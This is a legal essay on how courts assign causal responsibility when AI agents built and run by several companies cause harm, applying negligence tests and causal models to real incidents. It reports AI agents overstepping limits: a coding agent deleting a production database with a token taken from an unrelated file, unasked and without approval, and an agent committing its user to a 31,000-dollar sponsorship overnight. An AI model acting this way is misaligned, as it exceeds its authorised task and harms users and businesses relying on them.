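# Causal responsibility for harm from AI systems built and run by several parties

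## Who is in the chain when an AI agent causes harm, and how courts test for causation

Causal responsibility is the legal link between what a person or company did and a harm that someone suffered. Courts look for it in tort law, where an injured person claims compensation, and in criminal law, where the state prosecutes and punishes. The link is rarely in doubt when one driver hits one pedestrian, but it is harder to trace when an AI agent is involved. An agent is a program in which a language model receives a task in ordinary words and works through it in steps, taking actions on other computer systems such as editing files, sending messages or moving money. Several companies usually supply the parts, and someone else gives the instructions. If the agent wipes a database or pays the wrong supplier, a court has to work out whose conduct caused the loss.

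Lawyers and researchers disagree about how courts should assign responsibility for harm from an AI system that several parties built and run. Some argue that ordinary causation law already handles cases with several wrongdoers and will handle AI too. Others would calculate each party's responsibility from a formal model of the causes, or make one party liable for the whole harm. All of these approaches start from the same set of parties and the same few tests for causation.

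### The parts of an agent and the parties behind them

A language model on its own only produces text. The model developer trains it and supplies it to others. A deployer builds the model into an application or runs such an application in its own business. The application sends the model instructions and turns some of the resulting text into actions. To act on anything outside the application, the agent needs tools, such as a payment service, a mail server or a cloud host, each of which has a tool provider. Tool providers control access with credentials, often an access token, which is a long string of characters that gives whoever presents it the powers the provider attached to it. The user gives the agent its task and is sometimes also the victim.

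Each party controls a different part of what happens. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, an essay for the consultancy Seikouri, Brinsa (2026) distinguishes between the companies that write the agent's standing instructions and decide whether it must ask for confirmation, the company that gives it credentials and sets its limits, and the person who types the request. He also notes that an instruction such as "never delete customer data" makes a deletion less likely, but the agent's credentials determine whether it can delete the data at all, and so how much damage it can do.

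The parties' knowledge is just as uneven. A tool provider sees a request with a valid token and may not know that a language model wrote it. A user knows which data matter to the business, but not how the developer trained the model. Srinivasan points out on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that when an agent calls another company's tool mid-task, no single party has a full view of the chain of decisions. When one agent hands work to others, the deployer may not even know which agents took part.

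### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 involved all of these parties. An AI agent deleted production data belonging to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. PocketOS hosted its database with Railway, a cloud provider, and wrote code with Cursor, a tool made by Anysphere. Cursor was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, appeared the day after the deletion. Railway replied a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab.

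On Friday, April 24, the Cursor agent was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to send Railway commands, and Railway's system deleted the volume at once. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

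The volume held the live database. The backups seemed to have been lost with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived at their counters to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane wrote all this before Railway recovered the data, and he announced the recovery on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. The harm was therefore a weekend of disruption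 and emergency work, not the permanent loss that the early headlines described.

The two companies still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full authority and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had account-wide access, the broadest kind. But he conceded that Railway's token-creation process did not make the choice obvious. Cooper described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token. ABC News also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and printed no reply from either.

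Much of the publicity went to the agent's reply when Crane asked it for an explanation. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This reply is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautioned, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and can become apologetic to please the user. One of the rules the agent quoted was a blunt order never to guess. The only one about destructive actions concerned commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, so a defence lawyer could argue that it did not cover deleting a cloud volume.

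Without any judgement about blame, the parties did or omitted the following.

| Party | Role | Act or omission |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model developer | Trained and supplied the model that generated the deletion request |
| Anysphere | Deployer | Built Cursor and its standing instructions; the application sent the request with no person approving it |
| Railway | Tool provider | Carried out API deletions immediately, although its dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo them; issued a token with account-wide powers; made the backups look unavailable after the deletion |
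| PocketOS | User and victim | Gave the agent its task and some safety rules; left the token in a file within the agent's reach; had no usable backup of its own newer than three months |
| Car-rental businesses | Victims | Relied on PocketOS's software |

Other observers assign the roles differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Anthropic and Anysphere as developers and PocketOS as the deployer. Its automatic classification gives "AI" as the main cause of the risk. A court could not hold the AI itself liable, because only human beings and legal persons such as companies can owe compensation.

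### The steps of a negligence claim

Suppose one of the rental businesses sues over the Saturday it lost. Its most likely claim is negligence, the area of tort law that covers carelessness, and it must prove five things. First, the defendant owed it a duty of care. Second, the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have. Third, the breach contributed to the harm (factual causation). Fourth, the harm was closely enough connected to the breach for the defendant to be liable (legal causation, or "proximate cause" in American courts). Fifth, the business suffered damage of a kind that the law compensates.

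A claim must pass every one of these steps, and this one might fail before a court reached causation. The rental business lost money and time but suffered no injury or physical damage, and English and American courts are reluctant to recognise a duty of care to protect strangers from purely financial loss. That difficulty would not arise if an agent running a pump or a hospital's drug orders injured someone. The PocketOS facts are still useful for testing causation, so we will assume that the business was owed a duty of care.

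The law needs a concept of legal causation because chains of factual causes have no natural end. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a doctor who carelessly fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. A child is born as a result, grows up and commits a murder. The murder would not have happened without the doctor's mistake, yet no court would hold the doctor responsible for it. Judges have no precise definition of this limit. They describe harm as remote, indirect, unforeseeable or coincidental, often as if these words meant the same thing, though the decided cases show that they do not. The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose *Restatements* of the law many American courts follow. Its third *Restatement* of tort law replaces the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability"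 because, as Open Casebook explains, the issue is whether the defendant should answer for a harm that it did help to cause.

### The but-for test, applied to each party

For factual causation, courts mostly use the but-for test, under which a defendant's conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* treats this as by far the dominant explicit test in both tort and criminal law, and attributes its appeal to the fact that people already care whether the defendant made a difference.

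In a negligence case, the court should imagine away the careless aspect of the defendant's conduct, not the defendant's whole existence. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Smith, who injures someone while driving a Mercedes at sixty miles an hour among houses. Both details describe the same journey, but the speed can count as the careless aspect of the driving and the make of the car probably cannot. It would likewise be a mistake to ask whether PocketOS would have lost its database if Claude had never existed. PocketOS would presumably have used another model, and nobody knows what that model would have done. The claimant has to name a failing and show that correcting it would have prevented the harm. Nobody has proved a failing against any of the four companies, so the failings below are assumed for illustration.

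If more careful training by Anthropic would have made the model stop at the credential mismatch and ask the user, then no deletion request would have gone out and the rental business would have operated normally that Saturday. On that assumption, Anthropic's failure to train the model more carefully is a but-for cause of the harm.

For Anysphere, we assume that a careful builder would have made Cursor hold every destructive request until a person approved it. Anysphere's failure to do so passes the test if that person would have read the request and refused it, which seems likely. But Crane did not state which approval settings PocketOS had chosen in Cursor. If PocketOS had itself switched off such a check, the missing check would count against PocketOS.

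Railway is the easiest case. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, and if the API had included the same delay, someone could have reversed this one within minutes. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that change and gave this kind of incident as the reason. Railway's handling of the backups also passes the test, but for a different harm. Although it did not cause the deletion, it may well have caused the lost Saturday, because PocketOS could have restored the data on Friday evening if the backups had still shown up as available.

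The remaining party, PocketOS, left a working token where the agent could find it. This failing passes the causation test, because without that token the agent could not have made the deletion unless it found another. PocketOS's choice of an account-wide token, when narrower ones existed, may not pass. Abdelwahab described workspace and project tokens as limiting the area a token reaches, but he did not say they could allow managing domains while blocking the deletion of volumes. A token for the live site's domains would have had to reach the live environment, which also held the database, so the deletion might still have gone through. In that case, choosing the broad token was not a cause of the deletion, although leaving it in the file was.

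All four parties therefore have at least one failing that passes, and the reason lies in the structure of the incident. Write M for the model generating the request, C for the application sending it without approval, T for a working token within reach, and R for Railway carrying it out with no chance to undo. The harm H needed all of them:

H = M and C and T and R

If any one of these had been absent, H would not have happened, so each is a but-for cause. Engineers build layered safeguards so that any single layer is enough to stop an accident. When an accident happens anyway, every layer has failed, and each failure passes the but-for test. Besides the four companies, the list of causes includes whoever introduced the credential mismatch and the engineer who set the task that day. As Wright and Puppe (2016) recount in *Causation*, the philosophers Arthur Schopenhauer and John Stuart Mill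 held that the cause of an event, strictly speaking, is the entire set of conditions that together suffice for it. Singling out one of those conditions as "the" cause requires a further reason.

The test excludes Railway's promotion of its MCP server, a special connection for AI agents, as a cause of the deletion. Crane complained at length that Railway was promoting the server to customers with live data, but the agent never used it. The agent called the older API directly, and the deletion would have gone ahead if Railway had never advertised anything. The complaint may still be a strong criticism of Railway as a business.

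### Substantial factors and sufficient sets

The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. In the standard example, two people set separate fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so under the test, neither person caused the loss. Most courts reject that result, and they have two main ways to avoid it.

One approach is to ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The first two *Restatements* of tort law, from 1934 and 1965, adopted this wording, and many American courts still use it. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a 1920 Minnesota case about merging fires, the court upheld the railway's liability because its fire had been a material element in the destruction. The wording suits fires and pollutants that mix, and it allows for differences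 of degree. But Wright and Puppe object that "factor" merely restates the causal question, while "substantial" adds a judgement about importance that belongs to the separate question of responsibility. The PocketOS facts support their objection. One juror could find Railway's instant deletion substantial and the model's training minor, another could find the opposite, and neither could use the wording to show the other wrong. English courts use a related phrase, "material contribution", under which a party can count as a cause because it contributed to the damage, even though the but-for test fails for that party alone.

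The alternative is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré laid the ground for it in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, gave it its name and developed it. Under this test, conduct is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. A court would apply it in roughly this way:

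1. Collect conditions that really existed and that were together enough to produce the harm.
2. Leave out everything the set does not need, including any rival cause.
3. Take the defendant's conduct out of the set. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, the conduct was a cause.

For the merging fires, one such set contains the first fire, oxygen, dry fuel, the wind and a house still standing. Without that fire the set is no longer sufficient, so the first fire is a cause. The second fire is also a cause, by the same reasoning applied to a set built around it. The conditions in a set must be actual, so if the second fire arrives when the house is already ash, its set lacks a standing house and that fire is not a cause.

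In the PocketOS case the NESS test and the but-for test agree, because M, C, T and R belong to a single sufficient set. Wright and Puppe regard the but-for test as a special case of theirs, valid whenever there is only one such set. Critics reply that calling conditions "sufficient" presupposes reliable generalisations, which are scarce outside physical processes. Diseases develop in no settled pattern, and human decisions are even less regular. The criticism also applies to language models, which can respond differently to the same instructions on different runs. Nobody can state a law by which that task and that mismatch had to end in a deletion request. In this incident the problem affects only that link, because once a valid token and a deletion request had reached Railway, the rest followed mechanically.

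Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS test and that acceptance is growing among courts that learn of it. But Wright is the test's leading advocate, and courts still ordinarily use the but-for test.

### Cause, liability and share

An incident like this one raises three separate questions: whether a party caused the harm, whether it is liable, and how much of the loss it has to pay. Wright similarly separates causation from legal responsibility and from the final allocation of liability, but people who argue about such incidents often confuse the three.

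A party can cause harm without being liable for it. Anthropic's conduct might be a but-for cause of the harm, yet Anthropic might not be liable because it took reasonable care or because a court finds the harm too remote from anything it did. A party can also be liable for harm that its own conduct did not cause. For example, an employer is liable for an employee's careless driving because the law makes the employer bear that risk. Under strict liability, which applies for example to many defective products, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove causation.

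Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 does not settle which of several companies caused a given loss. Srinivasan notes that where the systems of three companies interact, the statute also does not specify which of them loses this defence.

The last question is each party's share of the loss. When several parties each contributed a necessary condition, courts commonly hold every one of them liable for the entire loss and leave them to recover portions from one another. Under American law, those portions depend on each party's degree of fault and the strength of its causal connection, according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The but-for test cannot determine the portions because its result is only yes or no. Crane called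 Railway's failures "arguably worse than Cursor's" because they exposed every customer on the platform. This is a point about fault, which might affect Railway's share but could not make Railway any more of a cause.

The legal effect of a fact can also depend on who sues. The token in the file is a reason to make PocketOS a defendant if a rental business sues, but a reason to award PocketOS less if PocketOS sues Railway.

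## The view that existing causation law is enough

The but-for test produced an answer for every party to the PocketOS deletion, although judges developed it long before language models existed. Many lawyers expect the rest of existing law to work just as well. They see an AI agent as one more means by which people and companies harm others, and think courts can use existing rules to determine who caused the harm. They accept that some of these cases will be difficult and expensive, but do not think the difficulty calls for a new theory of causation or a special liability statute.

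### The Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms

The fullest version of this view comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on July 7, 2026. Six barristers drafted it in consultation with a wider group of academics and practitioners. It covers only unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales.

The taskforce has some official standing but no power to make law. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) describes it as an initiative of LawTech UK, backed by the Ministry of Justice. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and senior civil judge in England and Wales. No court has to follow the Statement, and the law firm Mills & Reeve points out that the taskforce warns it is "not intended to be legal advice". But English judges have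 adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, so the judge in the first serious AI claim will probably read the new Statement too.

The taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous". Cross (2026), in *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms*, explains that a system is autonomous if nobody programmed its outputs in advance. The definition is not tied to any technique, so it covers a hospital's image classifier as well as Cursor's agent, and new engineering methods will not make it obsolete. It also captures the feature that seems to threaten existing law most, that no human chose the particular output that did the damage.

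Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce nevertheless sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to harm from AI failures, and in many cases no practical difficulty either. The elements of negligence support this view, because none requires the defendant to have chosen the harmful event or foreseen it in detail. A company that lets an agent delete files without approval can foresee that the agent will one day delete the wrong ones, even if nobody could predict which ones or when. Matthew Lavy, one of the six barristers, made a similar point, quoted in the Law Gazette: "In the real world there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI".

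The taskforce also relies on negligence's "track record of flexibility", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. On causation, for example, English courts have already accepted proof of a material contribution in some industrial disease and clinical negligence cases. The taskforce finds "no reason in principle" why they could not do the same for AI.

Lawyers who act for injured people are less confident. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) responded to the taskforce's January consultation draft. There, the taskforce suggested that courts might approach causation differently where evidence is hard to obtain, but added that it "remains to be seen" whether they would do so for AI. The association replied that this uncertainty makes such claims very risky for law firms, so an injured person may not find a lawyer at all. The existing law could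 then be adequate in principle but unavailable in practice to the people who need it. The taskforce regards the evidential problems as no worse than those in other fields, but England has too few decided AI cases to test that prediction.

### Users, application makers and model makers

Ordinary negligence law leads to different results for different parties, and users are the simplest case. Someone who carelessly misuses an AI system is liable as for any other carelessness, and an employer is liable for an employee who does so at work. Carelessness also counts against a user who is the victim. Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's example of a person who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards that another route would avoid. A court would probably reduce that person's damages.

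A professional can be careless by not using AI, if a competent colleague would have used it. The January draft gave the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers thought this too simple. In its view, a tool becomes part of the required standard only after large studies have shown its benefit and clinical guidelines recommend it. On either view, the standard of care changes with professional practice, without Parliament having to act.

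An AI developer's liability depends largely on what harm it could foresee. An application that reads chest scans has one purpose, so its maker knows who will suffer if it misses a tumour, and roughly how. The maker of a general-purpose model knows much less. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that model developers can shape an agent's underlying abilities but have limited insight into how others will use it. According to Legal IT Insider, the taskforce expects that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce also expects courts to be more likely to hold a developer liable for what its system does on its own if the system can do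 more without human input.

These two expectations conflict when a company builds an agent on a general model. The model Anthropic supplied for PocketOS's agent has many other uses, which counts against liability, but it could also carry out long tasks alone, which counts in favour. The outcome may depend on how precisely the court describes the harm. Anthropic could surely have foreseen that a coding agent might delete something valuable, but not that this agent would delete this volume with a token from an unrelated file. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can require approval before it edits files or runs commands, and a claimant would cite this as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

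### Why contract comes first

The taskforce considers contract before negligence. The parties to an AI system usually have contracts with their immediate suppliers and customers, and those contracts can set out in advance who bears which risk. Courts are used to interpreting and enforcing agreements, and the taskforce holds that AI as the subject of a contract "poses no special difficulty". Contract is especially important because agents often cause purely financial loss, which negligence law rarely compensates.

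A victim with a contract can also avoid much of the argument over causes. If a car-rental business's contract with PocketOS promised a working booking system, the business could sue PocketOS for breaking that promise. It would have to prove that the failure cost it money, but it would not have to prove which of the model, the application, the token or the cloud host was at fault. PocketOS would then seek compensation from its own suppliers.

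How much PocketOS recovered would depend on their terms, which may differ along the chain. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* warns that an application developer that is liable to its customers may be unable to pass all of that liability on to the developer of the underlying model, and then has to bear the difference. Contract also does little for outsiders, because under the rule of privity generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. A pedestrian knocked down by an AI-driven delivery robot has no contract with anyone in the chain and must rely on negligence or product liability.

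### The hospital that cannot hand over its duty

Under vicarious liability, an employer is automatically liable for a careless employee. The taskforce rejects extending this rule to AI agents. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that this is because vicarious liability makes one person liable for another person's tort, and an AI, which is not a legal person, cannot commit a tort.

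The logic is sound, but it can leave victims worse off when a company replaces a clerk with an AI agent. The company was automatically liable for the clerk's careless mistakes. If the agent makes the same kind of mistake, the victim has to show that someone was careless, perhaps in choosing or supervising the system, and it may be that no one was.

A "non-delegable" duty, which a party cannot discharge by giving the work to someone else, closes part of this gap. Employers owe such a duty to provide their workers with a safe system of work, and hospitals owe one to treat their patients safely. The taskforce's example, which A&O Shearman summarises, is an NHS trust that uses an outside company's AI tool for diagnosis. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took care in adopting the tool. The patient must still prove that the faulty diagnosis caused the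 injury, but need not identify which supplier went wrong. The trust can then seek a contribution from any supplier that is also liable for the damage.

This is one of the most useful tools in existing English law for a claim against many parties. But English courts recognise such duties only in certain relationships, usually where one side is vulnerable or dependent. A software company's ordinary business customers would struggle to show that they have such a relationship with it.

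### Kim's argument about human agency

The taskforce's approach assumes that tracing the causes of an AI system's output will lead back to people. Kim, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, defends that assumption at length in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (2023). The paper starts from the policy studies behind the European Union's AI legislation, which describe AI as autonomous, unpredictable and unexplainable. Readers of these studies can easily conclude that humans no longer control the risks, and that fault and causation no longer apply.

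Kim thinks it is misleading to describe a machine-learning system as making decisions. Its so-called decision is a statistical calculation by a model that software has fitted to data. The output depends on the input data, the algorithms, the software engineering and the environment in which the system runs, and people made choices about most of these. Kim therefore prefers to speak of "AI-mediated" harm, where others write of harm "caused by" AI. On this account, the real difficulty is that many people's conduct contributes to one result.

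The wrong description can lead to two kinds of mistake, which Kim calls "false negatives". Lawmakers may underestimate how much people can do to prevent the harm, and courts may fail to hold liable a person whose conduct led to it. A court could easily make the second mistake in the PocketOS case. A judge who accepted "rogue AI" as a full explanation would overlook the token in the file, the missing approval step and the instant deletion, each of which a person could have changed.

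European lawmakers have moved in Kim's direction. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. By 2020 it had dropped the idea, reasoning that harm from AI systems is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems".

Kim also stresses that a system's output follows from its input in a known and deterministic way. This is less convincing for today's agents, whose output is often partly random and which work with tools whose responses change. But the argument does not depend on determinism, because courts often deal with people who start unpredictable processes, and ask whether they took reasonable precautions. A more important limit is that the argument shows only that human causes exist, not which of them should lead to liability. Kim takes no side on whether liability should require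 fault.

### Yao's test: where did the agent leave its task?

Yao, at Stanford University, proposes a way to choose among the human causes, drawing mainly on American tort law. The proposal borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, in which each person intends the joint activity, their separate plans fit together, and each responds to what the other does. Yao does not claim that AI agents have such intentions. But users often treat an agent as a competent colleague and stop checking its work, and harm follows when the agent's steps no longer fit the plan the user believes they share. On this view, a court should search the interaction log for the point where the agent departed from the task the user had authorised.

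Yao distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift. Collaborative planning has two forms, depending on whether the agent or the human carries out the plan.

| Type of interaction | What happens | Existing doctrine | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person directs each step | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
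| Collaborative planning, agent acts | The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
| Collaborative planning, human acts | The AI system recommends and a person follows | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The developer, if the interface hid uncertainty; the professional, if it gave clear warnings |
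| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

Under the control test, an employer who controls how the work is done is liable for a worker's careless methods, but a firm that tells a contractor only what result it wants generally is not. The "frolic and detour" doctrine concerns employees who stray from their work. The employer remains liable for harm caused during a small detour, but not during a frolic, a substantial departure for the employee's own purposes.

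To classify a case, the court examines the specific step that did the harm and asks four questions:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Do the agent's stated sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had received?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or something that affected outsiders?

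A harmful step that served the user's goal counts as collaborative planning, even if the user never authorised it. If the log shows no connection between the step and the user's goal, or shows a new final aim, the agent has drifted. A high-risk step creates a duty to ask for confirmation, but high risk alone is not enough to place the step in either category.

Yao applies this to an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

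The sponsorship was a means of getting Heyneman to Davos, so Yao classifies the case as collaborative planning. Heyneman had not chosen the contacts or the terms, and a general request for meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment. The companies behind the agent may therefore be liable for letting it agree to payments without a spending cap or asking him to confirm. If Heyneman had knowingly given it a general power to pay or make contracts, his negligence would count too. A separate issue is whether the agent's promise bound him at all. *Law at the Speed of AI* quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock-market launch, in which the company calls it "unclear" whether and when an agent's actions can create binding obligations for its user.

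Banks face the same uncertainty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also quotes a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who said that the industry has no agreed standards for determining what a customer authorised an agent to do, or who is liable when it goes wrong.

The taskforce's reasoning about vicarious liability shows a weakness in Yao's comparisons. When a firm escapes liability for a contractor or for an employee acting outside the job, the victim can still sue the contractor or employee, but a victim cannot sue an AI agent. Yao addresses this by making the developer or deployer liable for a system that lacked proper checks. That may be good policy, but it does not follow from the doctrines about contractors and employees.

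The PocketOS case shows a further limit of Yao's test. The engineer had set a task, and the agent deleted the volume to fix a problem it met along the way, so this was collaborative planning. The third question has no clear answer, because the token technically allowed the deletion but PocketOS had created it for managing domains. The fourth is easy to answer, because the agent did something destructive without asking. The test therefore shifts the focus from PocketOS to its suppliers, but it gives no way to choose between Anthropic, Anysphere and Railway. Even in the Davos case, Yao concludes only that "the developer, tool provider, or deployer" may be liable.

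Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions. The framework also relies on logs that a likely defendant controls, and Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are incomplete.

### Guidance before the first cases

A drawback of flexible law is that it may tell people little until a court has decided their case. The Law Gazette quotes the taskforce itself as saying that nobody appears to have applied negligence to an AI failure in England so far. In *AI & liability* (2026), a comment on the January draft, Mishcon de Reya expected important uncertainties to remain until the courts could deal with them. In March 2026, Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, called for more clarity as professionals adopted AI and driverless taxi services prepared to launch. The society welcomed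 the final Statement in July, and its vice president, Brett Dixon, said it showed that the law could respond to AI.

Defenders of the existing law can answer that a statute would leave uncertainty too, as California's AB 316 does. Still, Railway had to decide how long to let customers undo a deletion, and "reasonable care" does not specify a number of hours. The first companies and victims to go to court will pay the legal costs of establishing what it requires.

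In the United States, the American Law Institute is drafting principles on civil liability for AI because the courts have not yet decided enough AI cases for a *Restatement*. Its Council approved the project in October 2024, and the law professors Mark Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan lead the drafting as its reporters. The participants listed in the institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* include judges, academics, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Richard Wright, the leading advocate of the NESS test. In Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld described the aim as finding out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". Ramakrishnan has separately published a "qualified defense" of negligence as the main basis of liability for developing and releasing foundation models,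 the general models on which others build.

The American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI is unfinished. Preliminary drafts exist, and the institute scheduled meetings about drafts for June and October 2026, but its *ALI Reporter* (2026) records no vote on any part of the project at the annual meeting in May. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it would be little help to a rental business that lost a day's trade.

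The Singapore authority's discussion paper reports a more cautious form of the same view. Most of its working group, which had more than 20 members of the legal community and met between March and May 2026, thought that contract and negligence could deal with many cases, though the law might need some adaptation. They also expected claimants, especially consumers, to face serious practical obstacles. Cost, delay or trade secrecy might keep the facts from coming out, and even with all the facts, a court might not know how to divide the blame.

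The group found it hardest to say who should bear the loss when every party has taken the relevant precautions and the agent still does something harmful that nobody anticipated. Under negligence law, the victim bears it because nobody was careless. The law already accepts that result for many accidents, but it is harder to defend when companies profit from a system they know will sometimes fail in ways they cannot predict. The group suggested that who benefits from the system might be relevant to who pays.

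## The view that responsibility should be calculated from a causal model

Under ordinary negligence law, a court can find that several companies caused one loss, but it has little help in comparing them. Yao's test, for example, gave no way to choose between Anthropic, Anysphere and Railway. Some computer scientists would compare them by writing equations for how the events depended on one another, then computing who caused the harm and to what degree. The mathematics dates from the early 2000s. In August 2026, two researchers at Duke University published a system that applies it to AI agents and reports the result as a negligence claim.

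### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) introduces the idea with a forest fire. The variable L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not. Likewise, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. If either event is enough to start the fire, the equation is FF = L or MD. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, it is FF = L and MD.

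Each equation sets the variable on its left and works in that direction only, like an instruction in a computer program. Background conditions, such as the weather or the arsonist's state of mind, have no equations, and the modeller takes their values as given. The equations then determine all the other variables, provided that no variable depends on itself through a loop.

The formula for the PocketOS deletion was already a small causal model. Adding a variable D, for a valid deletion request reaching Railway, splits it into two equations:

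D = M and C and T

H = D and R

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and ignores whatever normally determines it. Interventions let us express the but-for test mathematically. To see what would have happened if Railway had delayed the deletion, we set R to 0 and solve the equations again. D stays at 1, because its equation does not include R, but H becomes 0.

### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

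The but-for test fails when a backup cause was waiting. Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published a definition of causation in 2001 that was meant to handle such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. Write φ for the harm, X for one or more variables that might be its cause, and x for the values they actually had. The expression [X ← x′] means an intervention that gives X the different values x′. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

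1. X = x and φ both really happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative x′, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] makes φ false.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the but-for test, except that we may hold some other facts as they were while changing X. Halpern illustrates this with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If we remove Suzy's throw, Billy's rock breaks the bottle, so her throw fails the plain but-for test. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. There is no fact we could hold fixed that would make Billy's throw a cause in the same way.

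When lightning and a match would each have burned the forest, removing one leaves the other to burn it, even with other facts held fixed. Only removing both saves the forest, so under the definition the pair is the cause, and each event is "part of a cause". A court would presumably treat each part as a cause. Any single but-for cause also meets the definition, with no facts held fixed (W empty), so each of the four PocketOS failings qualifies.

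### From causes to degrees

A yes-or-no test treats a voter in a landslide like a voter in a close race. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore proposed a degree of responsibility:

degree = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on this party's conduct. A party that is not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch sides, making the vote 6–5, before any one of the remaining six could change the result. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual vote was 6–5, any one of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each of the six has degree 1. In a 1001–0 vote, k is 500 and each voter's degree is 1/501.

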